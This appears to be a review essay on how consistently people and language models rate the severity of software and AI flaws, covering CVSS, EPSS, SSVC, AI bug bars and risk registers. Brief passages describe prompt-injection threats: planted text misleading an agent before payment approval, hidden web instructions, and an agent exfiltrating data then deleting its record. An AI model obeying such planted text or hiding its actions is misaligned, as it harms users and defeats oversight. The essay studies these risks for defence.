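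Because the factors are averaged, raters can also disagree about several of them and still reach the same rating. Half a point on one factor changes the final score by about 0.24, and the Medium band runs from 4.0 to 6.9. If one rater's answers give a score of 5.5, another could score five factors half a point higher and still arrive at Medium. Near a boundary, a half-point disagreement on one factor can change the rating. Aviv and colleagues' main example, in which an attacker plants misleading text before the user approves a payment, scores 7.2 (High), and half a point less on any one factor would make it 6.9 (Medium).

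Aviv and colleagues report agreement only for the bands, so it isn't clear how often the raters gave the same 21 answers. That matters because an engineer would use the separate answers to decide what to change about an agent.

The measured agreement also depends on the choice of statistic. The study's main measure, AC2, tends to give high values when most ratings fall in one band. It also counted near misses as partial agreement. On a four-band scale, the weighting used would count Medium against High as eight-ninths of a full agreement. Aviv and colleagues acknowledge both points and report alpha as a check. Alpha is still high at 0.80, but with only 25 threats the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.52.

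The result may not apply to AIVSS 0.8, whose formula raises the CVSS score instead of averaging it. With the same CVSS score and factor total, the 7.2 above would become 9.4, which is Critical. Raters whose scores fell in the same severity category under the old formula might land in different categories under the new one, or vice versa.

None of these studies gave its raters a bug bar, so they can't show whether raters agree more when they match an AI flaw to a written row than when they answer 21 questions about it. The SSVC ratings that Koscinski and colleagues obtained for 600 Microsoft flaws don't help either, because they all came from a single security team.

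## Do tools, training and language models make ratings more consistent?

People who rate the same flaw twice often rate it differently the second time, partly because the definitions are vague and partly because they overlook relevant facts. A tool that points out those facts might make ratings more consistent. *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026) tested such a tool on ordinary software flaws.

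### A tool that highlights keywords

The tool picks out keywords and shows them to people as they score a flaw with CVSS. Such a tool might highlight "remote" as a clue to where the attacker has to be. The 389 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people do tasks for pay.

The tool did not consistently improve participants' accuracy at any level of expertise. It could help with particular types of flaw, such as out-of-bounds writes, in which a program writes data outside its allotted memory, and with the metrics Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and Scope. The gain on Scope is the most interesting, because CVSS users agree on that metric only slightly more often than they would by guessing. But researchers who look at many metrics and types of flaw will usually see apparent gains on some of them, so these results need to be replicated.

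The main results are about accuracy, confidence and learning, not agreement between raters or time saved. Participants improved significantly on later tasks, which suggests the tool could be useful for training even if it doesn't help experienced raters much. Practice alone might explain some of that improvement.

The tool could also make people more confident, which has drawbacks if they are no more accurate. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on their experiment with 73 students and professionals, compared confidence with accuracy. When participants were confident, their odds of making an error were 29% lower on confidentiality and 36% lower on integrity. On the other five metrics, confident answers weren't clearly more accurate than doubtful ones.

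### Education, instructions and worked examples

In the same experiment, students who had specialised in security did better than students who hadn't. Their odds of an error were 59% lower on confidentiality, 54% lower on integrity and 64% lower on availability. They had no clear advantage on Attack Vector, Privileges Required or User Interaction.

This is evidence for the effect of three or four years of security education, but it is only weak evidence about training people to use a scale. All the participants attended the same CVSS seminar and had the same summary of the metrics, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The two groups of students also came from different universities, and other differences between them could have affected the results.

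Giving raters more information doesn't always help either. *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS* (2018) tested extra details in flaw descriptions on 67 students. The details changed the number of errors on some metrics, but they could also mislead. One added detail placed a flaw "post authentication" on the administrative interface of a Cisco device. A reader could take this to mean the attacker had to log in to the administrative panel, when the attacker only had to be authenticated on the network and able to reach the panel.

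Aviv and colleagues' raters all practised on worked examples, which may have helped them agree about threats to AI agents. There was no comparison group without the examples, so how much they helped is unknown.

### What a second rater adds

When two people rate a case independently, their random errors partly cancel out. The size of the benefit depends on how reliable one rater is. If reliability is measured by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases, then

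reliability of the average of *k* raters = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the reliability of one rater.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for this calculation, though for text quality rather than severity. Twelve graduate students rated items from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots. The average of all twelve students' ratings had a reliability of 0.90, which implies about 0.43 for one student and 0.60 for two. If one severity rater were as reliable as one of these students, adding a second would raise reliability by about the same amount.

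The formula assumes that the second rater hasn't seen the first rating. It also doesn't help with mistakes that raters share, since raters who make the same mistake can agree perfectly. For example, most participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues rated a realistic attack instead of the reasonable worst case.

A discussion might catch that mistake if one of the two raters has read the rules. It might also let the more senior rater win. Neither Wunder and colleagues nor Allodi and colleagues tested paired ratings followed by discussion, so their experiments can't show which outcome is more common. A team that tries it should keep both original ratings, because the final one won't show that the raters disagreed.

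### How accurately language models choose CVSS metrics

Language models can rate a case in seconds, which makes them attractive to teams with a backlog. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) gave six models the written descriptions of more than 31,000 ordinary software flaws and asked for the eight base metrics of CVSS 3.1. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the metrics in the CVE List.

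The baseline in this table is the accuracy of someone who always picks the most common level without reading the description.

| Metric | Baseline | Least accurate model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 73% | 79% | 88% |
| Attack Complexity | 84% | 78% | 85% |
| Privileges Required | 50% | 58% | 72% |
| User Interaction | 63% | 75% | 89% |
| Scope | 68% | 69% | 77% |
| Confidentiality | 45% | 56% | 76% |
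| Integrity | 37% | 56% | 78% |
| Availability | 40% | 51% | 68% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate model on every metric except Attack Vector, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 89%. GPT-5 scored 85% on Attack Complexity, but always answering "Low" would have scored 84%, and the other five models fell below that. GPT-5's 78% on Integrity is much better evidence of skill, because always giving the most common answer would have scored only 37%.

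GPT-5 rated single metrics correctly 79% of the time on average, but a score depends on all eight metrics. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight right for only about 15% of flaws. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in badly described cases, but it must still be well below 79%.

The models also made many of the same mistakes. All six were wrong about availability for 28.7% of the flaws, compared with about 0.4% if their errors had been independent. (The overlap figures are only approximate. Jafarikhah and colleagues also report that all six were wrong about Attack Complexity in 17.9% of cases, which is impossible if GPT-5 was wrong in only 15.3%.) Agreement from a second model is therefore much less reassuring than agreement from an independent rater. When Jafarikhah and colleagues trained classifiers to combine the six models' answers, average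 accuracy was only one percentage point higher than with GPT-5 alone.

They conclude that the descriptions often leave out facts the models need. That is plausible, since people rating impact also complain about missing context. But part of the evidence is GPT-4o's explanations of its own errors, which cited missing information and may themselves be wrong. Simple measures of how informative a description was, including its length, didn't predict accuracy.

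All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But no model can reliably work out a fact that isn't in the description unless its training data covered the flaw. When Jafarikhah and colleagues added the CVE identifier to the prompts for 1,000 flaws, accuracy jumped because the models could recall the published ratings. The researchers removed the identifiers for the main test but acknowledge that the models might still have recognised some descriptions. A newly discovered AI flaw would have no published rating to recall.

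### Training a model on past ratings

Training a smaller model on thousands of past ratings often works better than prompting a general one. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Isogai and colleagues found that a trained version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, beat GPT-4o-mini on most CVSS metrics. The review also cites *AutoCVSS*, by Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues (2025), in which models trained on enough labelled data made smaller errors than GPT-4o did with 24 examples in its prompt.

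Marchiori and colleagues, also cited there, found that general models did better on Attack Vector and Attack Complexity, while trained classifiers did better on the three impact metrics.

For AI failures, the condition about labelled data matters most. Public databases hold many scored software flaws but few scored AI failures, so a team rating AI failures would probably have to rely on prompting a language model with a few examples. When Jafarikhah and colleagues tested prompts with zero, two, five and ten examples on 6,000 software flaws, two examples worked best.

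### Label, score or vector?

A model can express the same severity judgement as a label, a number or a set of metrics. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) collected all three for each flaw and found that they were rarely consistent. The model's score matched the score that the CVSS formula calculates from the model's metrics in only 3.4% of cases. Its label matched the severity band of its score in 37.0% of cases.

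The results for a model without task-specific training were:

| What the model wrote | Correct severity band | Average error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| A label | 20.8% | – |
| A score | – | 1.58 points |
| Metrics, converted with the formula | 43.5% | 2.08 points |

Asking the model for the metrics and calculating the score with ordinary software is therefore the better way to get a severity band. Large errors were less common, though, in the scores the model wrote itself. This is odd because those scores were supposed to follow from the metrics, but the model may have been guessing typical scores close to the average.

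Training raised the share of correct severity bands to 69.6%. A much simpler method, which considers only the words that appear and how distinctive they are, reached 65.3%. Most of the achievable accuracy apparently comes from learning which words go with which ratings. This works well for common software flaws but could fail badly for an AI incident described in unfamiliar terms.

### Would the model say the same thing again?

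Jafarikhah and colleagues did not measure whether a model gives the same metrics for a rerun or reworded case. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to 0 where they could. That should remove most random variation between runs, but a model could still change its answer when a synonym replaces a word in the description.

Language models have been inconsistent on related tasks. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite a test by Ullah and colleagues in which eight models looked for vulnerabilities in code. The models gave inconsistent answers, and minor changes to the code could break their reasoning. Li and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues in which leading model judges failed to keep consistent preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases. Neither study concerned severity, so that fraction is not an estimate for CVSS scores or bug bars.

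Li and colleagues also reran their experiment with two models at four temperatures, and the models' agreement with people changed little. This is only indirect evidence of stability, because individual ratings can change while overall agreement stays the same.

### The length of the scale

Li and colleagues mainly asked whether the choice of scale affects how well model judges agree with people. Six models and the twelve students rated 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six sets of text tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether a statement is toxic. None of the tasks involved rating the severity of a flaw or incident.

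The 0 to 5 scale gave the best agreement between the average model rating and the average human rating, and 0 to 10 gave the worst. Since both DREAD and CVSS give their results on a scale that runs to 10, this could look like a reason to abandon them. The rest of the figures, all intraclass correlations, suggest otherwise:

| Scale | Models with people | Models with each other | Women with each other | Men with each other |
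|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.904 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.836 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.947 | 0.920 | 0.898 |

The models agreed with each other slightly better on the 0 to 10 scale than on the other two. The largest change was among the six men, who agreed with each other noticeably less on that scale. Agreement with the models was lower on the 0 to 10 scale than on the 0 to 5 scale, by 0.09 for the men and 0.03 for the women. Much of the 0 to 10 scale's apparent weakness may therefore come from these six graduate students rather than from the language models.

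The best scale also varied by task. The 0 to 5 scale was best on four of the six tasks, including toxicity, the task closest to rating harm. The 0 to 100 scale was best for comparing sentences, and the 0 to 10 scale was best for open-ended chatbot answers. With only 25 items per task, some of these differences could be due to chance.

The result also doesn't favour coarse scales over fine ones, because raters could use fractions on all three scales, so a 3.7 out of 5 was as precise as a 7.4 out of 10. Li and colleagues didn't test named levels such as Low and Critical, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a model would apply a four-level bug bar more consistently than a numeric scale.

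A model's ratings on the three scales didn't always agree closely after conversion. For toxicity, the average intraclass correlation was 0.95, but for open-ended answers it was only 0.74, and for one model, Mistral 7B, it was 0.48. An organisation that changes from a ten-point scale to a five-point one should therefore have the model rate old cases again instead of dividing their scores by two.

### Repeating the same mistake

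A model could give the same rating every time and still be wrong. In Jafarikhah and colleagues' test, GPT-5 got availability wrong for about 10,000 flaws. Errors by thousands of different people would partly cancel out, but a model's errors can all lean the same way. The models often rated an attack as needing no user action when the database listed it as required. This bias would matter a great deal for AI flaws under Microsoft's bug bar, where the need for a click can lower the severity.

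The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to rate harm from AI incidents, carries the same risk. If the model misapplies the boundary between two levels, it may repeat the error in hundreds of incidents. The ratings would be consistent, and a trend drawn from them might still be right, but the number of incidents at each level would be wrong.

A model can also look consistent because it avoids extreme scores. In an essay-grading experiment, *MAGIC* (2025) found that a model's scores stayed close to the average while people used the full range. If a model rated severity this way, its ratings would rarely conflict, but it would also rarely rate a catastrophic failure as catastrophic.

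Most of these studies treat the published ratings as correct. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* criticises this assumption because scoring habits differ between types of organisation. It cites an experiment in which language models learned the habits of individual organisations with more than 70% accuracy. For the Copilot flaw CVE-2025-32711, a model that had learned from Microsoft's rating would rate Scope as Changed, while one that had learned from NIST's would rate it as Unchanged, and each would be marked correct when tested against its own source.

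The same problem affects claims that models outperform people. Zhang (2026), in a thesis on scoring vulnerability reports, describes a trained model that predicted the severity level with 73% accuracy and did better than human experts. If a model is trained on a database and the test treats that database's ratings as correct, the model has an advantage unrelated to judging severity, because it has learned how the database's raters tend to score. The experts may have good reasons to score differently.

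### Measured practices and recommended ones

Several practices have some measured support, though none of the measurements comes from rating AI failures:

| Practice | Measured benefit | What people or models rated |
|---|---|---|
| Using raters with a security education | Fewer errors on impact metrics (Allodi and colleagues) | Ordinary software flaws |
| Consulting the official documents while scoring | More accurate scores (Wunder and colleagues) | Ordinary software flaws |
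| Averaging independent ratings | Higher reliability (Li and colleagues) | Text, including chatbot answers |
| Training a model on past ratings | More correct severity bands (*Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*) | Ordinary software flaws |
| Calculating the band from a model's metrics | More correct severity bands than its written labels (same study) | Ordinary software flaws |

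Consulting the documents correlates with better scoring but may not cause it, since careful people may both read the rules and score well for other reasons. It is still the practice in the table that takes the least effort.

The support for other practices comes from recommendations or from studies without a comparison group. These practices include discussion after independent ratings and worked examples, despite the high agreement in Aviv and colleagues' study. In the journal version of the student experiment, Allodi (2020) pointed to methods from other fields for correcting experts' biases, calibrating their judgements and pooling their opinions, but did not try them on CVSS. Jafarikhah and colleagues recommend fuller vulnerability descriptions. The Cisco example is a reason to test such descriptions on raters first, because an accurate detail can still lead someone to the wrong answer.

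## Does the same rating mean the same thing in different cases?

Even consistent raters can produce ratings that aren't comparable. People compare ratings in four ways, and each can go wrong for its own reasons:

- Between cases: a team sorts its own list of flaws, all rated under one scheme.
- Between organisations: a customer sets Microsoft's CVSS scores beside another vendor's.
- Between schemes: a manager has a CVSS score for one flaw and an SSVC decision for another.
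- Over time: a company checks whether this year's failures are worse than last year's.

Almost all the measurements come from ordinary software. Comparing ratings is harder for AI because AI failures cause more kinds of harm and one model can run in thousands of different products.

### Similar descriptions, different scores

Two flaws that are alike should get the same score. Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *The Flaw Within*, tested this on 124,034 ordinary software flaws in NVD. Their method had four steps:

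1. A language model converted each written description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings got similar numbers.
2. A clustering program grouped descriptions whose numbers were close, and the researchers split each group by type of flaw.
3. A second program picked out the details that matter most for severity, such as what access the attacker needs. Entries stayed together only if these details matched.
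4. If any entry in a group had a different score from the rest, the whole group counted as inconsistent.

The inconsistent groups contained 12,866 entries, about a tenth of the total. In one group, two flaws in NETGEAR devices had descriptions that differed only in the models and versions affected, but one scored 6.8 (Medium) and the other 7.2 (High).

The total of 12,866 overstates the number of odd scores because it includes every entry in an inconsistent group. If seven entries in a group score 5.4 and one scores 4.3, all eight count. Inconsistent groups had about eight entries on average. The grouping was also only 79% accurate when Zhang and colleagues checked it against 1,000 entries they had grouped by hand. Grouping errors don't affect the 8,034 entries with word-for-word identical descriptions, and 2,350 of these (29%) belonged to a group with differing scores.

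Even when flaws have identical descriptions, their different scores may be right. Three flaws in HPE Data Protector, a backup program, had the same one-sentence description, that an attacker could run code remotely, but were scored 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5. The original reports showed that only the first flaw allowed this. The second let an attacker stop the program from working, and the third needed local access. Somebody had apparently copied the first description into the other two entries. In another pair, the error was in the ratings. According to both descriptions, the attacker had to persuade a user to click a link, but one entry's vector recorded that no user interaction was necessary.

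Entries differed on Privileges Required in about half of the inconsistent groups, and much less often on Scope. This is surprising, since the CVSS users Wunder and colleagues surveyed agreed least on Scope. NVD's analysts may have shared a convention for Scope that people working at different companies lacked.

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, a later study by the same first author, shows that the measured inconsistency depends heavily on which flaws count as "the same". Microsoft had published 291 groups of flaws with identical descriptions, and 207 of the groups (71%) contained different vectors. Many organisations write descriptions from templates, so the study then required the type of weakness and the product to match as well. That left 159 groups, of which 75 (47%) were still inconsistent. Much of the apparent inconsistency had therefore come from comparing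 flaws that were not alike.

### Between organisations

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* also compared NVD's vectors with those from 266 organisations that publish their own. For 73% of the organisations, the typical flaw's vector differed from NVD's on at least one of the eight metrics.

A flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers, shows how such differences change a score. All the sources in this table agreed on the other six metrics. The scores come from applying the CVSS formula to their choices.

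| Source | Attack Complexity | Privileges Required | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Two analysts who carried out the attack | Low | High | 7.7 |

Red Hat and the two analysts reached the same score for opposite reasons, so a customer who compared only the scores would wrongly think they agreed. Red Hat considered the attack difficult but open to anyone, while the analysts considered it easy for someone who already had full control inside the container.

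Organisations can be right to score the same vulnerability differently. SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical each distribute a version of Linux, and a distributor may turn on a security feature that makes an attack harder. A lower score is then accurate for that distributor's customers, and requiring every distributor to publish the same score would make some scores less accurate. The same would apply to two companies that run one AI model behind different safeguards.

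The study reports that disagreement with NVD has fallen. By a second measure, 48% of organisations typically differed from NVD before 2025, and 16% did between February 2025 and March 2026. This measure counts a flaw that NVD hasn't scored as agreement, because a customer would probably treat it that way. NIST had a large backlog in the later period, so some of the new agreement may just reflect missing scores. But descriptions also became longer, which could have produced a real improvement.

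### What EPSS predicts

Comparisons between schemes often include EPSS, a forecast that put the Copilot flaw CVE-2025-32711 at about 7%. According to EPSS documentation quoted by CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, the score is the probability of "observing any exploitation attempts" in the next 30 days, so failed attacks count too.

A machine-learning model calculates the probability every day from facts such as the vendor, the flaw's age, the words in its description, its CVSS metrics and whether attack code is public. The model learns from past attacks, and *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes training the third version on 6.4 million observed attempts.

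Unlike a CVSS score, a probability has a true zero, so 10% is twice as likely as 5%. Anyone with records of attacks can also check the forecasts, because attackers should target about one in ten of the flaws that get 10%. Attackers ignore most flaws, so most should get low probabilities. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of attacks on around 12,000 vulnerabilities a month. That is roughly 4% of the 318,000 or so published flaws that the current version covers, so the Copilot flaw's 7% was above average.

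### Four schemes, 600 flaws

Koscinski and colleagues applied four schemes to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. These were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, a prediction tool that two of the researchers had built (Microsoft has an unrelated index of the same name). An SSVC rating depends on how much an organisation relies on the product, so the team gave each flaw three SSVC ratings, for low, medium and high reliance.

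The schemes showed almost no agreement. To calculate kappa, the researchers divided each scheme's range into four equal parts for comparisons involving SSVC and ten for the rest. Every kappa fell between −0.01 and 0.03. Only five flaws appeared on all four schemes' lists of the 100 highest-rated flaws.

The kappa figures say less than they seem to, because equal-width bins almost guarantee disagreement with EPSS. Take five invented flaws:

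| Flaw | CVSS score | CVSS bin | EPSS probability | EPSS bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 6th | 0.2% | 1st |
| B | 6.5 | 7th | 0.5% | 1st |
| C | 7.5 | 8th | 1% | 1st |
| D | 8.8 | 9th | 3% | 1st |
| E | 9.8 | 10th | 8% | 1st |

Both schemes rank the flaws in the same order but never place a flaw in the same bin, and kappa is 0. In the real data, the order wasn't identical, but Koscinski and colleagues found a weak to moderate correlation between the CVSS and EPSS rankings that kappa didn't reflect.

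The lists of top flaws don't depend on the bins, so they are better evidence that the schemes set different priorities. Tied scores made some of the lists much longer than 100 flaws. The four lists share five flaws, only slightly more than the two or three that unrelated lists of about those lengths would share by chance.

These schemes can disagree without any of them being wrong, because CVSS rates how bad a flaw is, EPSS forecasts whether attackers will try to use it, and SSVC recommends what to do. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument, and its data support it. The paper compares schemes on flaws in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. Schemes meant to measure the same thing mostly ranked the flaws alike. EPSS, extended to cover a year, had a rank correlation of 0.77 with IronMiner,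 a Lockheed Martin system that also estimates the likelihood of exploitation, while both correlated only moderately with CVSS.

Koscinski and colleagues also tested EPSS on 1,226 flaws that CISA had listed as exploited. Only 19.9% had reached a probability of 50% before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no EPSS score by then. The researchers conclude that EPSS often fails to give warning. These low scores matter to someone who waits for a score above 50% before acting, but they don't show that the probabilities are wrong. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a 5% chance each, attackers should exploit about 50 of them, and all 50 would look like failures to anyone who examined only the exploited flaws.

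CVSS gave 12 of the 13 exploited flaws in the main sample a score of 7 or more, but more than half of all 600 flaws also scored that high. The researchers argue that all 13 should have scored above 9 because attackers were using them, which treats a severity score as a forecast of exploitation.

Combining the schemes doesn't solve the problem. Hellsten and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of CVSS, EPSS and SSVC, with the SSVC outcomes converted to 2, 5, 8 and 10. In their formula, EPSS runs from 0 to 1 while the other two go up to 10. With equal weights, a flaw that attackers will certainly exploit would score only a third of a point more than an otherwise identical one they will certainly ignore. They call the formula a heuristic and leave testing it to later work. A team would do better to keep the ratings separate, for example by selecting the flaws with severe consequences and sorting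 those by likelihood.

### How many cases can a scale separate?

CVSS has 101 possible scores, from 0.0 to 10.0, but many flaws can share one. In Koscinski and colleagues' sample of 600 flaws, a team that asked for the 20 highest-scoring flaws would have received 198, because the flaw in 20th place had the same score as 178 others beyond the top 20. Adding decimal places would not separate flaws with the same vector, since the formula gives them the same score.

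Coarse scales for AI incidents can have the same problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used a scale that included Negligible, Minor and Substantial, and 96% of its self-driving vehicle incidents fell into the first two levels. Only three incidents were rated Substantial. For most pairs of incidents, such a scale can't show which was worse.

### When the scale itself changes

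A new version of a scheme can change scores even when the flaws have not changed. Hellsten and colleagues compared versions 2 and 3 of CVSS on 113 flaws. The scores differed by 1.52 points on average and by 5.70 at most, and the average score rose from 6.37 in version 2 to 7.55 in version 3. A company that switched versions partway through the year could report a sharp rise in severity that came entirely from the new formula.

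The gap between the two versions' exploitability sub-scores was even larger, at 5.37 points, mostly because the sub-score goes up to 10 in version 2 but only to 3.9 in version 3. The order of the flaws on this sub-score changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

The meaning of an EPSS figure has changed as well. When Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, introduced it, it gave the probability of exploitation in the first twelve months after a flaw became public. It now covers the next 30 days from whichever day someone looks it up. Hellsten and colleagues convert the present figure to a full year with this formula:

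yearly probability = 1 − (1 − 30-day probability)^(365/30).

The Copilot flaw's 7% becomes 59%. Both figures describe the same forecast, but 7% sounds like a remote possibility and 59% like roughly even odds. The 59% is probably too high. The formula treats each month as independent, with the same odds, but a flaw that attackers ignored last month is more likely than average to be ignored again. Hellsten and colleagues themselves call the assumption naive.

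The forecasting model changes too. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from Empirical Security, the company that builds the model, announced a fifth version for 15 June 2026. The company reports that the new version scored 0.633 and the old one 0.514 on a test where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. If these results hold up, the new figures are better, but a flaw's probability may have jumped on 15 June without any change in attackers' behavior.

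Anthropic's jailbreak scale is designed so that a jailbreak's level falls when other tools catch up. A drop in the number of severe jailbreaks over a year could therefore mean that the model's safeguards improved, or that the other tools available to attackers did.

### Can different harms share one scale?

Suppose a company has three open cases, all labelled Critical. An assistant leaks customers' files, a jailbreak gives attackers expert help with hacking, and a benefits-screening model wrongly rejects claims from thousands of disabled people.

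Giving the three cases the same label wouldn't mean they were equally bad, because the labels would come from very different rules. The rating under Microsoft's AI bug bar would depend on what an attacker could steal, while the rating on Anthropic's scale would depend, among other things, on how much the jailbreak made possible beyond what existing tools already allow. Neither scheme covers the benefits model, so its label would need another basis, perhaps the number of people affected.

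A scale that covers different kinds of harm treats certain amounts of each as equally severe, whether or not its designers intend this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave its experts severity anchors that define Substantial harm as 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, which makes one casualty roughly equivalent to $1 million. Catastrophic harm starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The value placed on a life is therefore about a tenth as high in the Catastrophic category, presumably unintentionally. The study acknowledges that its anchors may not be equivalent, and says that "authoritarian lock-in" might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

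The best argument for a common scale is that people have to set priorities even without one. A team that must handle all three cases will start with one of them, and without a written rule for comparing them, the choice may depend on which manager complains most. A written rule can be wrong, but others can see it and object. The same study needed a common rubric to compare 24 very different AI risks, and a government deciding where to send inspectors would need one too.

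The best argument for separate scales is that a rater usually has neither the knowledge nor the authority to decide how many leaked files equal one wrongly refused benefit. Security engineers can judge what an attacker could steal, but whether that matters more than discrimination depends on values, and informed people disagree about it. Someone with different values also can't recover the separate judgements from a merged rating.

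Researchers can do a lot without merging ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* uses data with 30 severity ratings for each incident, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and three ways the harm could arise. *AI Harmonics* (2025) compares categories of harm by counting how often each one affects different groups of people. This method requires ranking the groups by severity of harm but not measuring how far apart they are, though someone still has to decide which groups' harm is worse.

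For AI failures, the argument for separate ratings is stronger, provided that the organisation also has a common set of responses. All three cases could require a senior manager's decision the same day. The shared label would then describe urgency, as SSVC's outcomes do, without implying that the harms are equal. If the team can't handle all three at once, the manager has to choose an order and defend it, and others can use the separate ratings to challenge that choice.

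### The same flaw in a chat window and a payment agent

The same flaw in the same model can do different harm depending on what the model can access. If a model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a web page, the worst result in a chat window with no tools is probably a misleading answer, which the user may or may not believe. In an assistant that can read the user's mailbox and send messages, the flaw can expose private correspondence. An agent with access to payments can be made to send money to a thief.

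A single severity rating for the model would therefore be too high for some customers and too low for others. Ordinary software has this problem too, but a language model has an unusually wide range of uses, and the company that trained it may not know what customers have connected it to.

One solution is to rate what the agent does. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale from L0 to L6 that grades the worst action in an agent's log. A program checks whether each action used special privileges, went beyond the scope of the task or was irreversible. At L0, the agent does only what the user asked or refuses the planted instruction. In the example for L6, the agent sends content to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use tools, one defence appeared to stop every attack by the usual yes-or-no measure, but the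 agent had still leaked something outside its scope.

These ratings are comparable across agents only if the agents had the same tools during the test. An agent without a payment tool can't make a fraudulent payment, however badly its model behaves. A good result in a chat-only test is therefore weak evidence of what will happen after a customer connects the model to a bank account.

The severity of a failure depends as much on who is exposed to it as on the tools involved. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that a chatbot that reinforces delusions poses a different kind of risk to a user who already has psychosis. Some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but they don't use the results in severity ratings. The paper suggests raising an incident's severity rating when it affects vulnerable people.

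A model developer could publish several ratings for each flaw, one for each common type of deployment: chat only, access to private data, and the ability to take actions or make payments. Customers could then use the rating for the deployment closest to their own. This would take more work than publishing a single rating, but far less than having every customer rate the flaw from scratch.

### What a published rating needs

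A rating that people can compare has to come with enough information to show what it measured. For the Copilot flaw, that would be:

| Information | Microsoft's rating of CVE-2025-32711 | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme and version | CVSS 3.1 | Avoid comparing it directly with a score from version 2 or 4.0 |
| Rater | Microsoft | Allow for an organisation's scoring habits |
| Vector, or the matched row of a bug bar | An attack over the network with low complexity, no privileges and no action by the user; Scope is Changed; the impact is High on confidentiality, Low on integrity and None on availability | Find the exact judgement behind a disagreement, such as the one with NIST |
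| Date | June 2025 | Check whether the facts or the available tools have changed |
| Deployment | A hosted assistant that can read a user's email, files and chats | Judge whether the rating fits another product |
| Kind of harm, and whether it happened | Exposure of confidential data; no customers affected | Keep potential harm apart from actual harm |

Anyone reporting a forecast such as an EPSS score should also give its time window and the version of the model that produced it. Raters of jailbreaks should name the tools they used as a baseline.

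A short explanation of any debatable choice would also help. According to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, NVD's analysts can more easily reach the same vector as a vendor when the vendor publishes its reasons. Vendors tend to explain only unusual choices, such as rating an attack as difficult, and not usual ones, such as rating an attack as easy. People don't yet agree on which choices are usual for AI systems, so raters should explain both kinds.

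## When do scores in an AI risk register claim more than is known?

Besides rating individual flaws, many organisations keep a risk register, which lists what could go wrong and gives each entry a likelihood, an impact and a combined rating. Most of the criticism of such ratings comes from older fields, such as oil drilling and workplace safety. The arithmetic is the same for AI, but AI teams usually have fewer past cases to base their numbers on.

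### How an entry gets its score

An online guide to AI risk registers from CSOAI uses five levels for likelihood and five for impact. Level 1 for likelihood is a chance of less than 1% a year, and the higher levels are:

| Level | Chance in a year | Financial impact |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–5% | Under $50,000 |
| 3 | 5–25% | $50,000 to $1 million |
| 4 | 25–75% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 5 | More than 75% | More than $10 million |

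The rater multiplies the impact level by the likelihood level. The guide's sample entry, "Algorithmic bias in credit decisions", has an impact of 5 because of likely enforcement and liability, and a likelihood of 3 because "testing history shows some disparity". Its score is therefore 15 out of a possible 25.

The likelihood score of 3 means that something has a 5–25% chance of happening in a year, but the entry doesn't make clear what. If tests already show a disparity, the bias isn't in doubt. Whether a regulator will act is still uncertain, and a test result is weak evidence about that. The reason given for the score supports the claim that there is a problem, but not the 5–25% estimate.

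Aona's *AI Risk Register Template* uses the same multiplication and comes with 30 AI risks already filled in. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) also includes a workbook and stresses that teams should be able to justify their view of each risk.

The Australian government's AI assessment tool uses words. In its *Threshold assessment*, officials choose a likelihood and a consequence, then look up the rating:

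| | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

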